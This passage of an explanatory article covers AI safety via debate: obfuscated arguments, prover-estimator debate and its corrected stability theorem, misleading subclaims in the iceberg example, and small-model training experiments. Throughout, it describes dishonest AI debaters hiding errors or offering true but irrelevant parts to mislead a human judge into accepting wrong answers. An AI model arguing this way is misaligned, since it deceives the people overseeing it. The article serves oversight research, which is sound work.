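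Breaking the disagreement into parts doesn't settle it. To defend "the energy approach usually works better", an AI debater could claim that the approach worked better on the first half of the problems the debater saw in training, and also on the second half. The opponent can challenge either claim, but neither debater is likely to remember the results for each problem. The debate about whether the argument is obfuscated then becomes another debate about parts nobody can check.

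This rule is useful when the honest debater can demonstrate the suspicious feature, and much less useful when they have only learned to recognise it. It is still better than a ban on length, because an honest debater can defend a long argument by explaining why any errors in it would be easy to find.

### Testing the debater who made the split

The honest debater could also challenge the opponent's claim to know the answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this might work for factoring. The honest debater multiplies two primes of their own choosing, gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and asks it the same kind of question about intervals. Only the honest debater knows the primes, so if the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, the honest debater can continue the debate on that question and win.

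The test works only if the honest debater can create questions with a hidden answer and the opponent cannot tell them apart from the questions in the real debate. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could answer "I don't know" to the planted questions and still claim to know the answers to the real ones.

Some problems don't allow planted questions. Suppose the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, turns into an output of a required form. The honest debater can't make up a puzzle of this kind with a known answer, because finding even one suitable input is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the output doesn't need to have a particular form, the debater can easily plant a question by picking an input, running the function on it, and asking the opponent to find an input that gives the same output. So a small change in the question can determine whether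 the test works.

One commenter objected that a fresh copy could always say "I don't know", since it really doesn't know the planted factors. The reply was that repeated answers like this should count against the debater if the planted questions are about as hard as the real ones, but that nobody yet knew how to define "about as hard" usefully.

Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments might work only in special circumstances that judges could learn to identify, because a debater making one has to spread the chance of error over many parts without contradicting themselves. The reply was that factoring differs from milder cases. When a debater offers the best plan they have found so far, an opponent with more computing time can often find a better one, and the organisers can see whether the verdict changes when one side gets more time. Extra time reveals much less in factoring, where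 a debater can search for months and have nothing to show until they find a factor. Nobody had shown that problems like this always have some other weakness that an honest debater could exploit.

All these rules still require the honest debater to find the error or explain why it is hard to find. In prover-estimator debate, the later protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater can win by giving reasonable probabilities for the parts of the claim.

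## Making the splitter show where the opponent is wrong

Suppose a programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses this example to explain a protocol in which the reviewer only has to estimate how likely each part is to work, without having to find a bug. The programmer then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

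In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, one debater, the prover, answers the question, splits claims into subclaims and chooses which subclaim to debate next. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover earns points by finding a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. The prover can't do this reliably if an argument hides its error from both debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected one of the protocol's central definitions in July 2026.

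### One round and its reward

At the start, the prover answers the question and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover receives a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too low, too high or about right.
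2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A random draw uses these probabilities to mark each subclaim true or false. A rule agreed in advance combines the marks into a verdict on the claim, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.
5. If the prover chose "too low", it receives the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If it chose "too high", the sign is reversed. "About right" earns nothing.
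6. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's probability for it carries over.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 60% chance of being true, and the prover said this was too low. The estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply a 90% chance. The verdict is 1 with 90% probability, in which case the prover gains 0.4 of the stake. Otherwise it loses 0.6. On average it gains 0.3, the gap between 60% and 90%. If the new probabilities had also implied 60%, the prover would have gained nothing on average, whether it had called the first estimate too low or too high.

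In the last round, a human judge's decision on the leaf replaces the random draw. Much like the saved copy in cross-examination, the prover has to supply its evidence for the leaf without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to what happened earlier. The payoffs are zero-sum between the prover and the estimator, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round until they reach 1 at the leaf.

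### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, but neither debater knows which, as in the factoring example.

The estimator correctly gives the false claim a probability of 0, so the prover gets no opening payment. It then estimates that exactly one of the ten parts is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each part therefore has a 90% chance of being true, but the claim's probability is still 0. This matches the first estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

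The prover now picks a part and claims that the 90% estimate is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and the estimate was 10 points too low, and one time in ten it is false and the estimate was 90 points too high. These errors average to zero, so the prover can expect to gain nothing. If the prover splits the part into ten more, the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. With q parts per claim, the estimator is usually off by 1/q after one split and 1/q<sup>2</sup> after two, and the prover still can't predict the direction of the error better than chance.

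The estimator has to describe how the parts depend on one another. If it treated them as independent and gave each a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, which contradicts the 0% it gave the claim. The prover could then collect points for the inconsistency.

This works only if the prover doesn't know where the flaw is. A prover that did know could pick a true part, say 90% is too low and gain 10 points every time. A commenter on the forum post raised this problem, and Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. Irving thought this would be true if the two models were similar and the estimator could see the prover's thoughts or context, but not if the prover were a much stronger or very different model.

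### When the estimator is the one lying

An honest prover needs protection too, because the estimator could give a true claim a low probability. The comparison between rounds protects the prover as long as small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the claim.

Suppose the claim that a drug works counts as true if more than half of 60 studies are good, meaning they are sound and found a benefit, and 40 of them are. If the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, it has to count at least ten of the 40 good studies as bad to keep its probabilities for the individual studies consistent with that. The best it can do is say that a random ten are bad, which gives each good study a 75% chance of being good, 25 points too low. The honest prover then picks one of the 40 and points out that its probability is too low.

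The estimator can try to spread this error out too. Suppose the claim about each study splits in the same way, with two thirds of its parts true and a majority needed. To stay consistent, the estimator now has to be 6.25 points too low on each true part. Its error shrinks by a factor of 4 at every split, so the protocol multiplies the stake by 4 each time to compensate. In a debate with two splits, the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

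| When the estimator's numbers become truthful | Its error by then | Stake | What the prover gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 100 points | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| At the second split | 25 points | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Never, so the judge exposes the error | 6.25 points | 1 | 1/16 |

The estimator loses 1/16 for the lie, no matter when the lie ends. If it had been truthful from the start, it would have lost only 1/64, at the opening.

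The number 4 measures how sensitive the whole claim is to errors in its parts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it ρ. A split is ρ-stable if estimating the probability of every part to within ε guarantees an estimate for the whole claim to within ρε. With 40 good studies out of 60, an error of one percentage point on each study can move the claim by at most four points. If only 31 of the 60 were good, the majority would be lost if one of them turned out to be bad, and ρ would be 31. If a claim needs all of its q parts to be true, ρ equals q.

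Li and colleagues call the same quantity "fractional block sensitivity", a measure that computer scientists already used to study how much of an untrusted proof a checker has to read. Their example is also a two-thirds majority, but with research papers instead of drug studies.

### The error in the first definition

The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the probability of each part given how the parts before it turned out. It required the verdict to stay nearly the same whenever all of these probabilities were nearly right. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each part is true, and allows the estimator to link the parts in any way.

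The difference matters because an estimator can put all its errors into one rare event. Suppose it gives a 4% chance that a random ten of the 40 good studies are bad, and a 96% chance that none are. Each study then has a 1% chance of being bad, so the prover can't gain more than one percentage point by challenging any one of them. But the estimator has lowered the probability of the drug claim by four points. If it had treated the studies as independent, each with a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten being bad would have been less than one in a hundred billion.

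The old definition didn't cover this estimator, because the estimator's conditional probabilities are badly wrong. If one good study is assumed to be bad, the estimator gives each of the others a 23% chance of being bad too. The honest prover still needs protection from this estimator, since the prover can challenge only one part at a time.

The 2025 theorem assumed splits in which the error in the claim is at most half the error in the parts. No useful rule can achieve this under the corrected definition. The estimator can always invent a 1% chance that enough parts fail together to overturn the claim, which changes the claim's probability by one percentage point and no part's probability by more than that. So ρ is always at least 1, and the larger it is, the smaller the protocol's opening rewards have to be.

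### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers questions that the debaters can split repeatedly, up to a depth limit d, into subquestions a person can judge. It has two parts, completeness and soundness.

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim it uses and every split is ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any estimator, however powerful. These conditions may fail on a small share of questions.
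- **Soundness.** For any prover, however it splits claims, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff at or below P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance. The size of this estimator is of the order of q·2<sup>3q</sup>·n·d<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>, where n is the length of the question in bits and the estimator can consult the prover at every step.

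A prover that is always right can therefore earn the full 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, while one that is right half the time earns about half as much. Only the first of these results assumes stability. A dishonest prover gains nothing by using delicate splits, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for the protocol's usefulness, not its safety.

The proof of soundness constructs the estimator by repeated correction. It starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then checks whether any test built from the prover's choices can tell these probabilities from the truth on average. If one can, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference and checks again. Each adjustment makes progress, so the process ends after a limited number of them, with an estimator whose errors the prover can't exploit.

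Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers to the subclaims. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but training would have to find it by other means.

The estimator also depends on the prover it faces. The theorem describes a Stackelberg game, in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models this way in *When Debate Fails* and did not get truthful debate.

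The allowance η must also be small compared with the honest payoff, or a prover could earn as much by lying. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the honest payoff is 1/4,096. Setting η to 1% of that makes 1/η<sup>2</sup> about 170 billion, before counting the other factors. This is only an upper bound, and a trained model might do well with far less, but "comparable to the prover" does not mean nearly the same size.

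### The cost of wide splits

The factor q·2<sup>3q</sup> depends only on the number of parts in each split, and it grows very quickly.

| Parts per split (q) | q·2<sup>3q</sup> |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 134,217,728 |

The growth is exponential because the proof gives the estimator a probability for every possible combination of true and false among the parts. With q parts there are 2<sup>q</sup> combinations, so eight parts have 256. For the 60 drug studies, the factor would be about 10<sup>56</sup>.

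A split can be both narrow and stable. If four out of six studies are good, one bad study overturns the majority, so ρ is 4, the same as with 40 out of 60. The factor for six parts is about 1.6 million, which is large but no longer absurd.

However, narrow splits remove much of the protocol's intended advantage. In ordinary recursive debate, picking subclaims at random catches a single hidden error in one debate out of q<sup>d</sup>. In prover-estimator debate, a prover that is always right earns on average about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> more reward than one that is always wrong.

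With 60 parts and three rounds of splitting, random challenging would catch the error once in 216,000 debates, while the new protocol's reward difference would be 1/256. With six parts, random challenging would catch it once in 216 debates and the reward difference would still be 1/256, so the new protocol's training signal is slightly weaker. Its signal is stronger in longer debates. After ten rounds with six parts, random challenging succeeds once in about 60 million debates, while the reward difference is about one part in 4 million.

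So the protocol helps most when q is much larger than ρ, but the size bound doesn't work when q is large. A model doesn't have to store a separate number for every combination, and for a simple majority it could probably describe the dependence in a few words. But the theorem doesn't cover such shortcuts, and the proof only works if q stays fixed as questions get longer.

### Correct arguments that lose

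No split is more delicate than an argument in which every part must be true. Suppose an honest prover offers a correct proof with ten steps, each resting on ten smaller ones, under a protocol set for ρ = 4.

A dishonest estimator can give the conclusion a probability of 0 and say that exactly one of the ten steps is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. The honest estimator gave the same numbers for the obfuscated argument. The prover picks a step and correctly says that 90% is too low. The estimator then gives each of the smaller steps a 99% chance of being true, and the judge finds the chosen one correct. The prover gains 0.01. A truthful estimator would have lost 1/64, or about 0.016, to the prover, so the estimator lost less by lying.

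The organisers could protect this proof by setting ρ to 10. The honest payoff would then be 1/10<sup>3</sup>, smaller than the 1/100 chance of catching an error by picking steps at random. The protocol can therefore either fail to reward such proofs or reward them so little that the training signal disappears.

Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is error-prone, so a conclusion that changes whenever a few answers change, as in a delicate argument, doesn't mean much. If a person has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging all 1,024 steps of an argument correctly is about 1 in 30,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the checks in medical and scientific reviews, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the overall result holds.

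But this argument is weaker for mathematics, where people trust many long proofs that would fail if one step were wrong, partly because a mathematician who understands the subject can usually see which lemma looks wrong. An honest estimator's probabilities could reflect that understanding, but the rewards don't force a dishonest estimator to use it.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making arguments stable by backing each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. John von Neumann used the same approach to show that engineers could build reliable machines from unreliable components. Majority voting handles the judge's random mistakes well, but it doesn't make a conjunction stable under the corrected definition.

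Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps. Each step has nine pieces of evidence, all favourable, and needs at least five of them to be good. The estimator can claim an 18% chance that exactly one step has failed because five of its nine pieces are bad. Each step then has a 1.8% chance of failing, and each piece of evidence has a 1% chance of being bad. So ρ is 18, compared with 10 for the same argument without any votes. A judge who knew that the pieces were independent could dismiss this claim, but the protocol gives the judge no way to establish that they are independent.

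Relying on independence also brings back a safety problem. If all nine pieces come from the same flawed dataset, the vote can favour a false claim, and a prover can win by defending that result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to establish independence some other way, such as by knowing how the evidence came about or by holding a further debate about whether it is independent.

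### Whether this solves the original problem

In the comments on the forum post, Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments were a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Irving agreed with the comment as a whole.

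Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the safety case sketch for debate, was less ready to agree. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments would have thought these arguments let dishonest debaters win. A protocol in which obfuscation harms only the honest side should be a significant advance for them.

Barnes replied that the original problem was always how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can already stop the dishonest side by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

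The ten-step proof supports Barnes on this point, because the estimator can give the same numbers for a sound proof and an obfuscated one. But besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol lets an honest prover win with a stable argument that has far too many leaves for anyone to read, and nobody has to decide whether the other side's argument is obfuscated.

When another commenter asked for an example of a claim that might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to conjunctions and proofs in which every step must be correct. Barnes was responding to the 2025 definition, which required the error about a claim to be smaller than the largest error about its parts. The corrected definition lets errors grow, so it no longer excludes these arguments, but the rewards for them are too small to be of much use.

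How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find better arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest side in the OpenAI physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For example, an honest debater could support the answer about the iceberg by calculating the forces, separately calculating the energy, and running a test in a kitchen sink. But Barnes also thought that in some cases a model may get the right answer without having a compact and stable argument for it, such as when it translates a language without any examples of correct translations.

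Pfau proposed a test that illustrates the difficulty. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another specific theorem. The judge can't see the proof. The dishonest debater can present a correct proof of its own that uses a different method. The honest debater would have to argue that its version is the one a textbook would choose, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. Neither Pfau nor Barnes reported results from such a test.

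### Making delicate splits lose outright

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. The first debater splits a claim and states whether each part is true or false. The second debater calculates ρ from these answers and the combining rule. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a part at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

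In the drug example, the second debater picks one of the 40 supposedly good studies uniformly at random. If the drug claim is false, at least ten of the 40 must be bad, so the chance of picking a bad one is at least one in four. Over d rounds, the chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With 60 parts, five rounds and a ρ of 4, that minimum is one in 1,024, although the tree has about 778 million leaves.

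The second debater only has to understand how the parts combine. It doesn't need to know anything about drugs or about what the first debater knows, which removes Irving's requirement that the estimator share the prover's knowledge. The guarantee also applies to each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good behaviour only on average over many questions. Each debater does best by following the rules whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

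Correct but delicate arguments still lose, and Li and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid. A protocol that can only ask human judges questions and learn their answers needs a number of questions proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>, even with an honest debater helping. For a proof with 1,024 separate steps that must all be correct, a checker would need more than 800 human judgments to be right at least 90% of the time.

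To do better, a protocol would have to use something other than the judges' answers. Classical results about interactive proofs avoid similar limits by using the inner workings of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues note that nobody can inspect human judgment this way. They leave open whether a protocol could use the debaters' similar abilities, which is close to what Barnes wanted. One such ability is mathematicians' sense of which lemma looks wrong.

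### What the debaters have to agree on first

Prover-estimator debate enforces some of the conditions for a well-formed decomposition and assumes others. The comparison between rounds holds the estimator to its earlier numbers. In the last round, the prover has to produce its evidence without knowing how the debate went, so it must commit to a single body of evidence. The reward scheme also discourages splits that are delicate or that the prover can't answer itself, because neither guarantees an honest prover a reward.

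The width, the depth limit and the combining rule are fixed in advance. The proofs assume that every subclaim has a definite answer, that the rule gives the right answer for a claim whenever the answers for its parts are right, and that splitting ends within d rounds at leaves a person can judge. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a prover that splits slowly or uses "the iceberg's displacement" in two senses.

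The proofs also treat the judge's answers as correct. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated claims with a positive tone as more probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could choose the tone that suits its case. The estimator might then contradict its own earlier estimates if it predicted the judge's biased answers, and would lose at the leaf if it ignored the bias. Irving agreed that such systematic errors can break the method.

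The combining rule is probably the hardest of these assumptions to meet in a debate in English. For the drug claim, the organisers must decide that a majority of studies is the right standard before anyone can calculate ρ. If a prover offers ten true statements about ice, the estimator should give each a high probability, even if none is relevant to the water level.

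## Offering parts that do not support the claim

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can mislead a judge with subclaims that are each true but together suggest something false. The honest debater has to choose one subclaim to dispute, and loses whichever one they choose because it is true.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to argue that the water level falls when an iceberg with an air bubble in it melts. They offer three subclaims:

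1. The air in the bubble escapes when the ice melts.
2. Ice takes up less space once it has melted.
3. The water from the melted iceberg takes up less space than the iceberg did.

If the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, its ice takes up about 98 litres, and a 10-litre bubble brings the total to 108. A floating iceberg pushes aside its own weight of water, which is 90 litres here, so the other 18 litres are above the waterline. When the iceberg melts, it becomes 90 litres of water, which exactly fills the space it took up below the waterline. The level therefore stays the same, even though a loss of 18 litres sounds like a good reason for it to fall. None of the subclaims is about the waterline, so the honest debater can't reach the error by disputing any of them.

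Zooming in relies on a false claim having at least one false part, but this is guaranteed only if the parts imply the claim. In the prime count that included 5 in two ranges, both subclaims were true but did not imply the total, which was wrong.

Barnes and colleagues often saw this tactic in the physics debates, though they give no figures. Dishonest arguments broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Unlike the victim of an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may know exactly what is wrong and only need a rule that lets them dispute it.

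### Making the support debatable

The 2019 rules let debaters object to the structure of an argument, but this objection and all others had to fit within a total of 250 characters. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano made it part of every round by adding a question to each argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" They call this meta-debate, but "support question" is more descriptive.

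The question compares answers because Barnes and Christiano had stopped asking judges whether claims were true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. Instead, each debater offers subquestions with answers, and the opponent can propose better answers.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would accept all three subclaims and zoom into the support question, so the next round would be about the actual mistake. They would argue that only the volume below the waterline affects the level, and that the 18 litres the iceberg lost were all above it.

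The support question makes the reasoning behind zooming in valid again. If all the subclaims are right, and "it falls" is the better answer given them, then "it falls" is the better answer. A debater defending a wrong answer must therefore be wrong about a subclaim or about the support question.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. It makes an inconclusive argument logically valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This works for any argument, however bad, because the added premise can contain the entire dispute. If a debater's only subclaims are that ice floats and that water is wet, the question of whether they support the claim is as hard as the original question.

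### What the judge has to understand

A judge can often settle a single subclaim, such as whether ice shrinks when it melts, by looking it up. To decide whether the subclaims support the main claim, the judge has to consider them together and notice what is missing. In the iceberg argument, the honest debater can point out that the waterline matters, but the judge still has to understand why.

The word "given" is also ambiguous. If the judge relies only on the answers in that round, an honest argument fails whenever it leaves out something obvious, which is hard to avoid in 250 characters. If the judge also uses everything else they know, irrelevant subclaims make no difference and the judge answers the original question. Barnes and Christiano don't say which reading they intend. The second reading seems closer to how people would understand the question, but it makes the question least useful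 when the subclaims are completely irrelevant.

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) had to define support precisely enough for people to label it consistently. Four of the researchers rated about 1,000 decompositions from one to five for sufficiency, meaning whether the premises gave enough reason to believe the conclusion. They also rated relevance and redundancy. A premise is irrelevant if the argument is no weaker without it, even when the premise is considered on its own. It is redundant if it adds nothing to the other premises.

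One decomposition was meant to show that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that the canyon's landscape has changed partly by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. The raters gave all three premises full marks for accuracy but gave the argument two out of five for sufficiency, because nothing in it showed that erosion had widened the canyon.

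The conclusion about erosion is correct, but a judge who only had to decide whether the argument was sufficient might reject it because its defender argued badly. This is why it helps to ask judges to compare answers.

Two raters had more than 30 written conditions to guide them but agreed on only 79% of the decompositions before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best earlier dataset in the comparison scored 0.34. The raters were experts working on fairly simple questions, so lay judges of a physics debate would probably agree less.

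### Splitting and stalling the support question

When a round is about the support question, the debaters make new arguments, and each raises its own support question. A dishonest debater can answer "your parts don't support your claim" with more parts that are true but irrelevant. The honest debater can then zoom into the new support question, but that uses another round and perhaps another recursion payment.

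Because both debaters present an argument in each round, the honest debater can explain the waterline directly instead of responding to every new batch of irrelevant facts. That should be enough if the judge can understand the explanation within the remaining rounds, but the support question doesn't guarantee that they can.

Most of the possible disputes in such a debate involve support. If each round offers three subclaims and one question about whether they support the claim, five rounds of splitting lead to 1,024 leaves. Of these, 781, or about 76%, are reached through at least one support question. A judge who is good at checking facts but bad at checking support would struggle with most of the tree.

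A debater can also hide an error in the support question. The logical construction of an obfuscated argument includes the claim "if A is true, then F is true", which is a support question, and the debater could split it as easily as any other claim. So although the rule lets the honest debater attack a misleading argument, the dishonest debater can respond with an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano don't report testing the support question on its own.

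Formal protocols avoid the question of whether the parts support the claim by setting a rule for combining them in advance. Most claims in English have no such rule, and the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate ran into this problem.

### Training small models to debate a story

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that one answer was correct. As in the original protocol, the prover split this claim and the estimator gave probabilities until they reached a leaf. A stronger model then decided whether the leaf was correct. Guan and Hou used gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 as judges, checking each leaf several times and taking a majority vote.

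The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, but were trained separately. Each training run lasted up to 100 iterations, with three full debates for every claim in a batch. The estimator was trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover was updated only in every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

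Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true. If about 60% were true, an estimator could have matched this accuracy by calling every subclaim true.

The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also had fluctuating Brier scores and average rewards near zero. The 8B run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

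In a transcript that Guan and Hou published from the trained 3B model, the prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the original answer, and the leaf had no direct connection to that subclaim. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

### Incompetence or strategy

In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the agents converged to strategies that "exploit estimator weaknesses" or to uninformative behaviour. The results fit only the second. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have earned more reward and moved away from its original behaviour. This prover did neither, and Guan and Hou say that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. The drift in the transcript looks like a small model failing to sustain its argument.

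They also argue that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not just a lack of scale. That may be true, but a run with about 20 prover updates can't show it, because too many other things could explain the failure, including small models and noisy verdicts from the checker.

Guan and Hou also used different rewards from the zero-sum payoffs of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They trained the estimator directly on the checker's verdicts and rewarded the prover partly for decompositions that led to correct answers. Their majority votes made the checker's verdict on a leaf steadier but didn't make the splits stable, because stability depends on how the parts combine.

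The most important difference for this tactic is that Guan and Hou describe no procedure for combining the answers to the subclaims. The checker's verdict on the leaf determined the labels for the subclaims above it and whether the original answer counted as correct, so a prover could win with a wrong answer by moving to any true statement about the story. There is no sign that this prover learned to do so, but a more capable one would have a strong incentive to.

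The experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou kept the debate trees shallow to save computation and didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim, but report no scores for them. They also don't report how often the trained debaters reached the right answer.

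A judge reading the transcript can't tell whether the prover offered a true but irrelevant claim by mistake or chose it deliberately because it was safe to defend. This needn't affect the verdict, since the argument fails either way. It matters to developers because a more capable model should make this mistake less often but may be better at doing it deliberately.

Researchers could test whether drift is strategic by counting the splits whose parts don't support the claim, across many transcripts because one can't show how their frequency changes. If it is, these splits should be more common when the prover defends a wrong answer, increase as training rewards them, and decrease when training stops rewarding them.

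### Checking parts automatically

Guan and Hou propose improving how claims are split into subclaims before doing any more reinforcement learning. Developers would collect splits from an untrained model and measure how closely each subclaim relates to its parent, either by comparing their meanings or by testing whether one entails the other. They would then train the estimator on the good splits. They would also test a version in which every claim has a fixed type, such as "quote evidence" or "contradiction", with required fields.

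The prover and the estimator would train together again only after that, with more estimator updates for each prover update and a stricter penalty for moving away from the original model. The stricter penalty is an odd remedy because the prover had barely moved away from that model.

Comparing meanings would probably catch a subclaim about an unrelated part of the story, but it is unlikely to catch the misleading iceberg argument because all three subclaims are about melting ice.

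An entailment test is more promising, provided it checks whether the claim follows from the parts. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) does the reverse, counting a part as valid only if it follows from the original sentence. That makes sense for splitting a sentence into its separate statements, but not for testing an argument. For example, "the water level changes" follows from "the water level falls" but gives almost no support for it. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a more suitable test, which checks whether all the parts together entail the original claim. They must be tested together because, when a count of primes is split into two halves, neither half alone implies the total.

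Results from software that splits text into statements can make argument checking look easier than it is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check of 410 statements that a model extracted from longer answers. Only one misrepresented its source, and the model missed only three others. However, the model only had to restate what the text contained, while a debater has to find separate reasons to believe a claim.

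Weir and colleagues examined how GPT-4 and ChatGPT decomposed claims into supporting premises. About three in four decompositions failed their test of whether the premises were sufficient to support the claim, and 49% contained at least one irrelevant premise. GPT-4 was also poor at judging these decompositions. With the full instructions and examples, it scored 59 out of 100 on science questions and 53 on questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia.

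### Newer models as judges of support

Models have improved a great deal since then, especially on formal arguments. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a system that combined a language model with fixed parsing rules judged short logical arguments with 98.9% accuracy. It also picked out the premises each argument needed, but chose the wrong ones in 16 of 190 cases, mostly because premises overlapped.

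Language models can still confuse a believable conclusion with a well-supported one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on arguments such as "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines." All three statements are true, but the first two don't support the third. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

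| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

Reasoning reduced the bias considerably, and Qwen3-14B, a newer model, recognised 99% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions when it reasoned first. But these arguments had only two premises and were about familiar categories. The bias would be particularly harmful in debates like the physics ones, where the wrong answer often sounds more believable. The judge would be too quick to accept true facts as support for the wrong answer when they don't support it, and to reject a valid argument for the right one.

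Fallacies in everyday arguments are harder to identify. In *ArgBench* (2026), three open models with 22 to 70 billion parameters never scored above 0.13 out of 1 at identifying fallacies in election debates. On a separate set of logical fallacies, their best score was 0.51. One of the models often got stuck in its reasoning and never completed the task, which partly explains these scores.

A judge also has to recognise when a statement neither supports nor contradicts a claim. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested a model that classified responses as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Against human labels, the model scored 0.95 for agreement, 0.93 for disagreement and 0.80 for neutral responses. If this pattern carries over to debate, judges will find irrelevance harder to recognise than contradiction.

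Judges may also look less closely at information they can use. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added an unsupported premise to the question in a maths word problem. Models were much less likely to check the premise if it contained a number they could calculate with. Nobody had told them to reject unsupported premises, so this was partly reasonable behaviour. It still suggests that the 18 litres in the iceberg argument could be more persuasive than a vague remark about melting, because the judge can use the figure in a calculation.

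### Using a logic solver

Ryu and colleagues use a program for the logical part of the check. A language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the premises imply the conclusion. A human expert checked 209 of the translations and found 99% correct. The solver can also remove irrelevant premises by finding those that no valid proof uses. An earlier version of the system left such premises in 32.2% of its reconstructed arguments.

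The test also shows how often current methods of writing out arguments leave gaps. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to restate existing arguments as premises that imply a conclusion, it succeeded 80.8% of the time on its highest reasoning setting and 51.7% with reasoning off. Their own system reached 100% because it sends invalid arguments back for revision.

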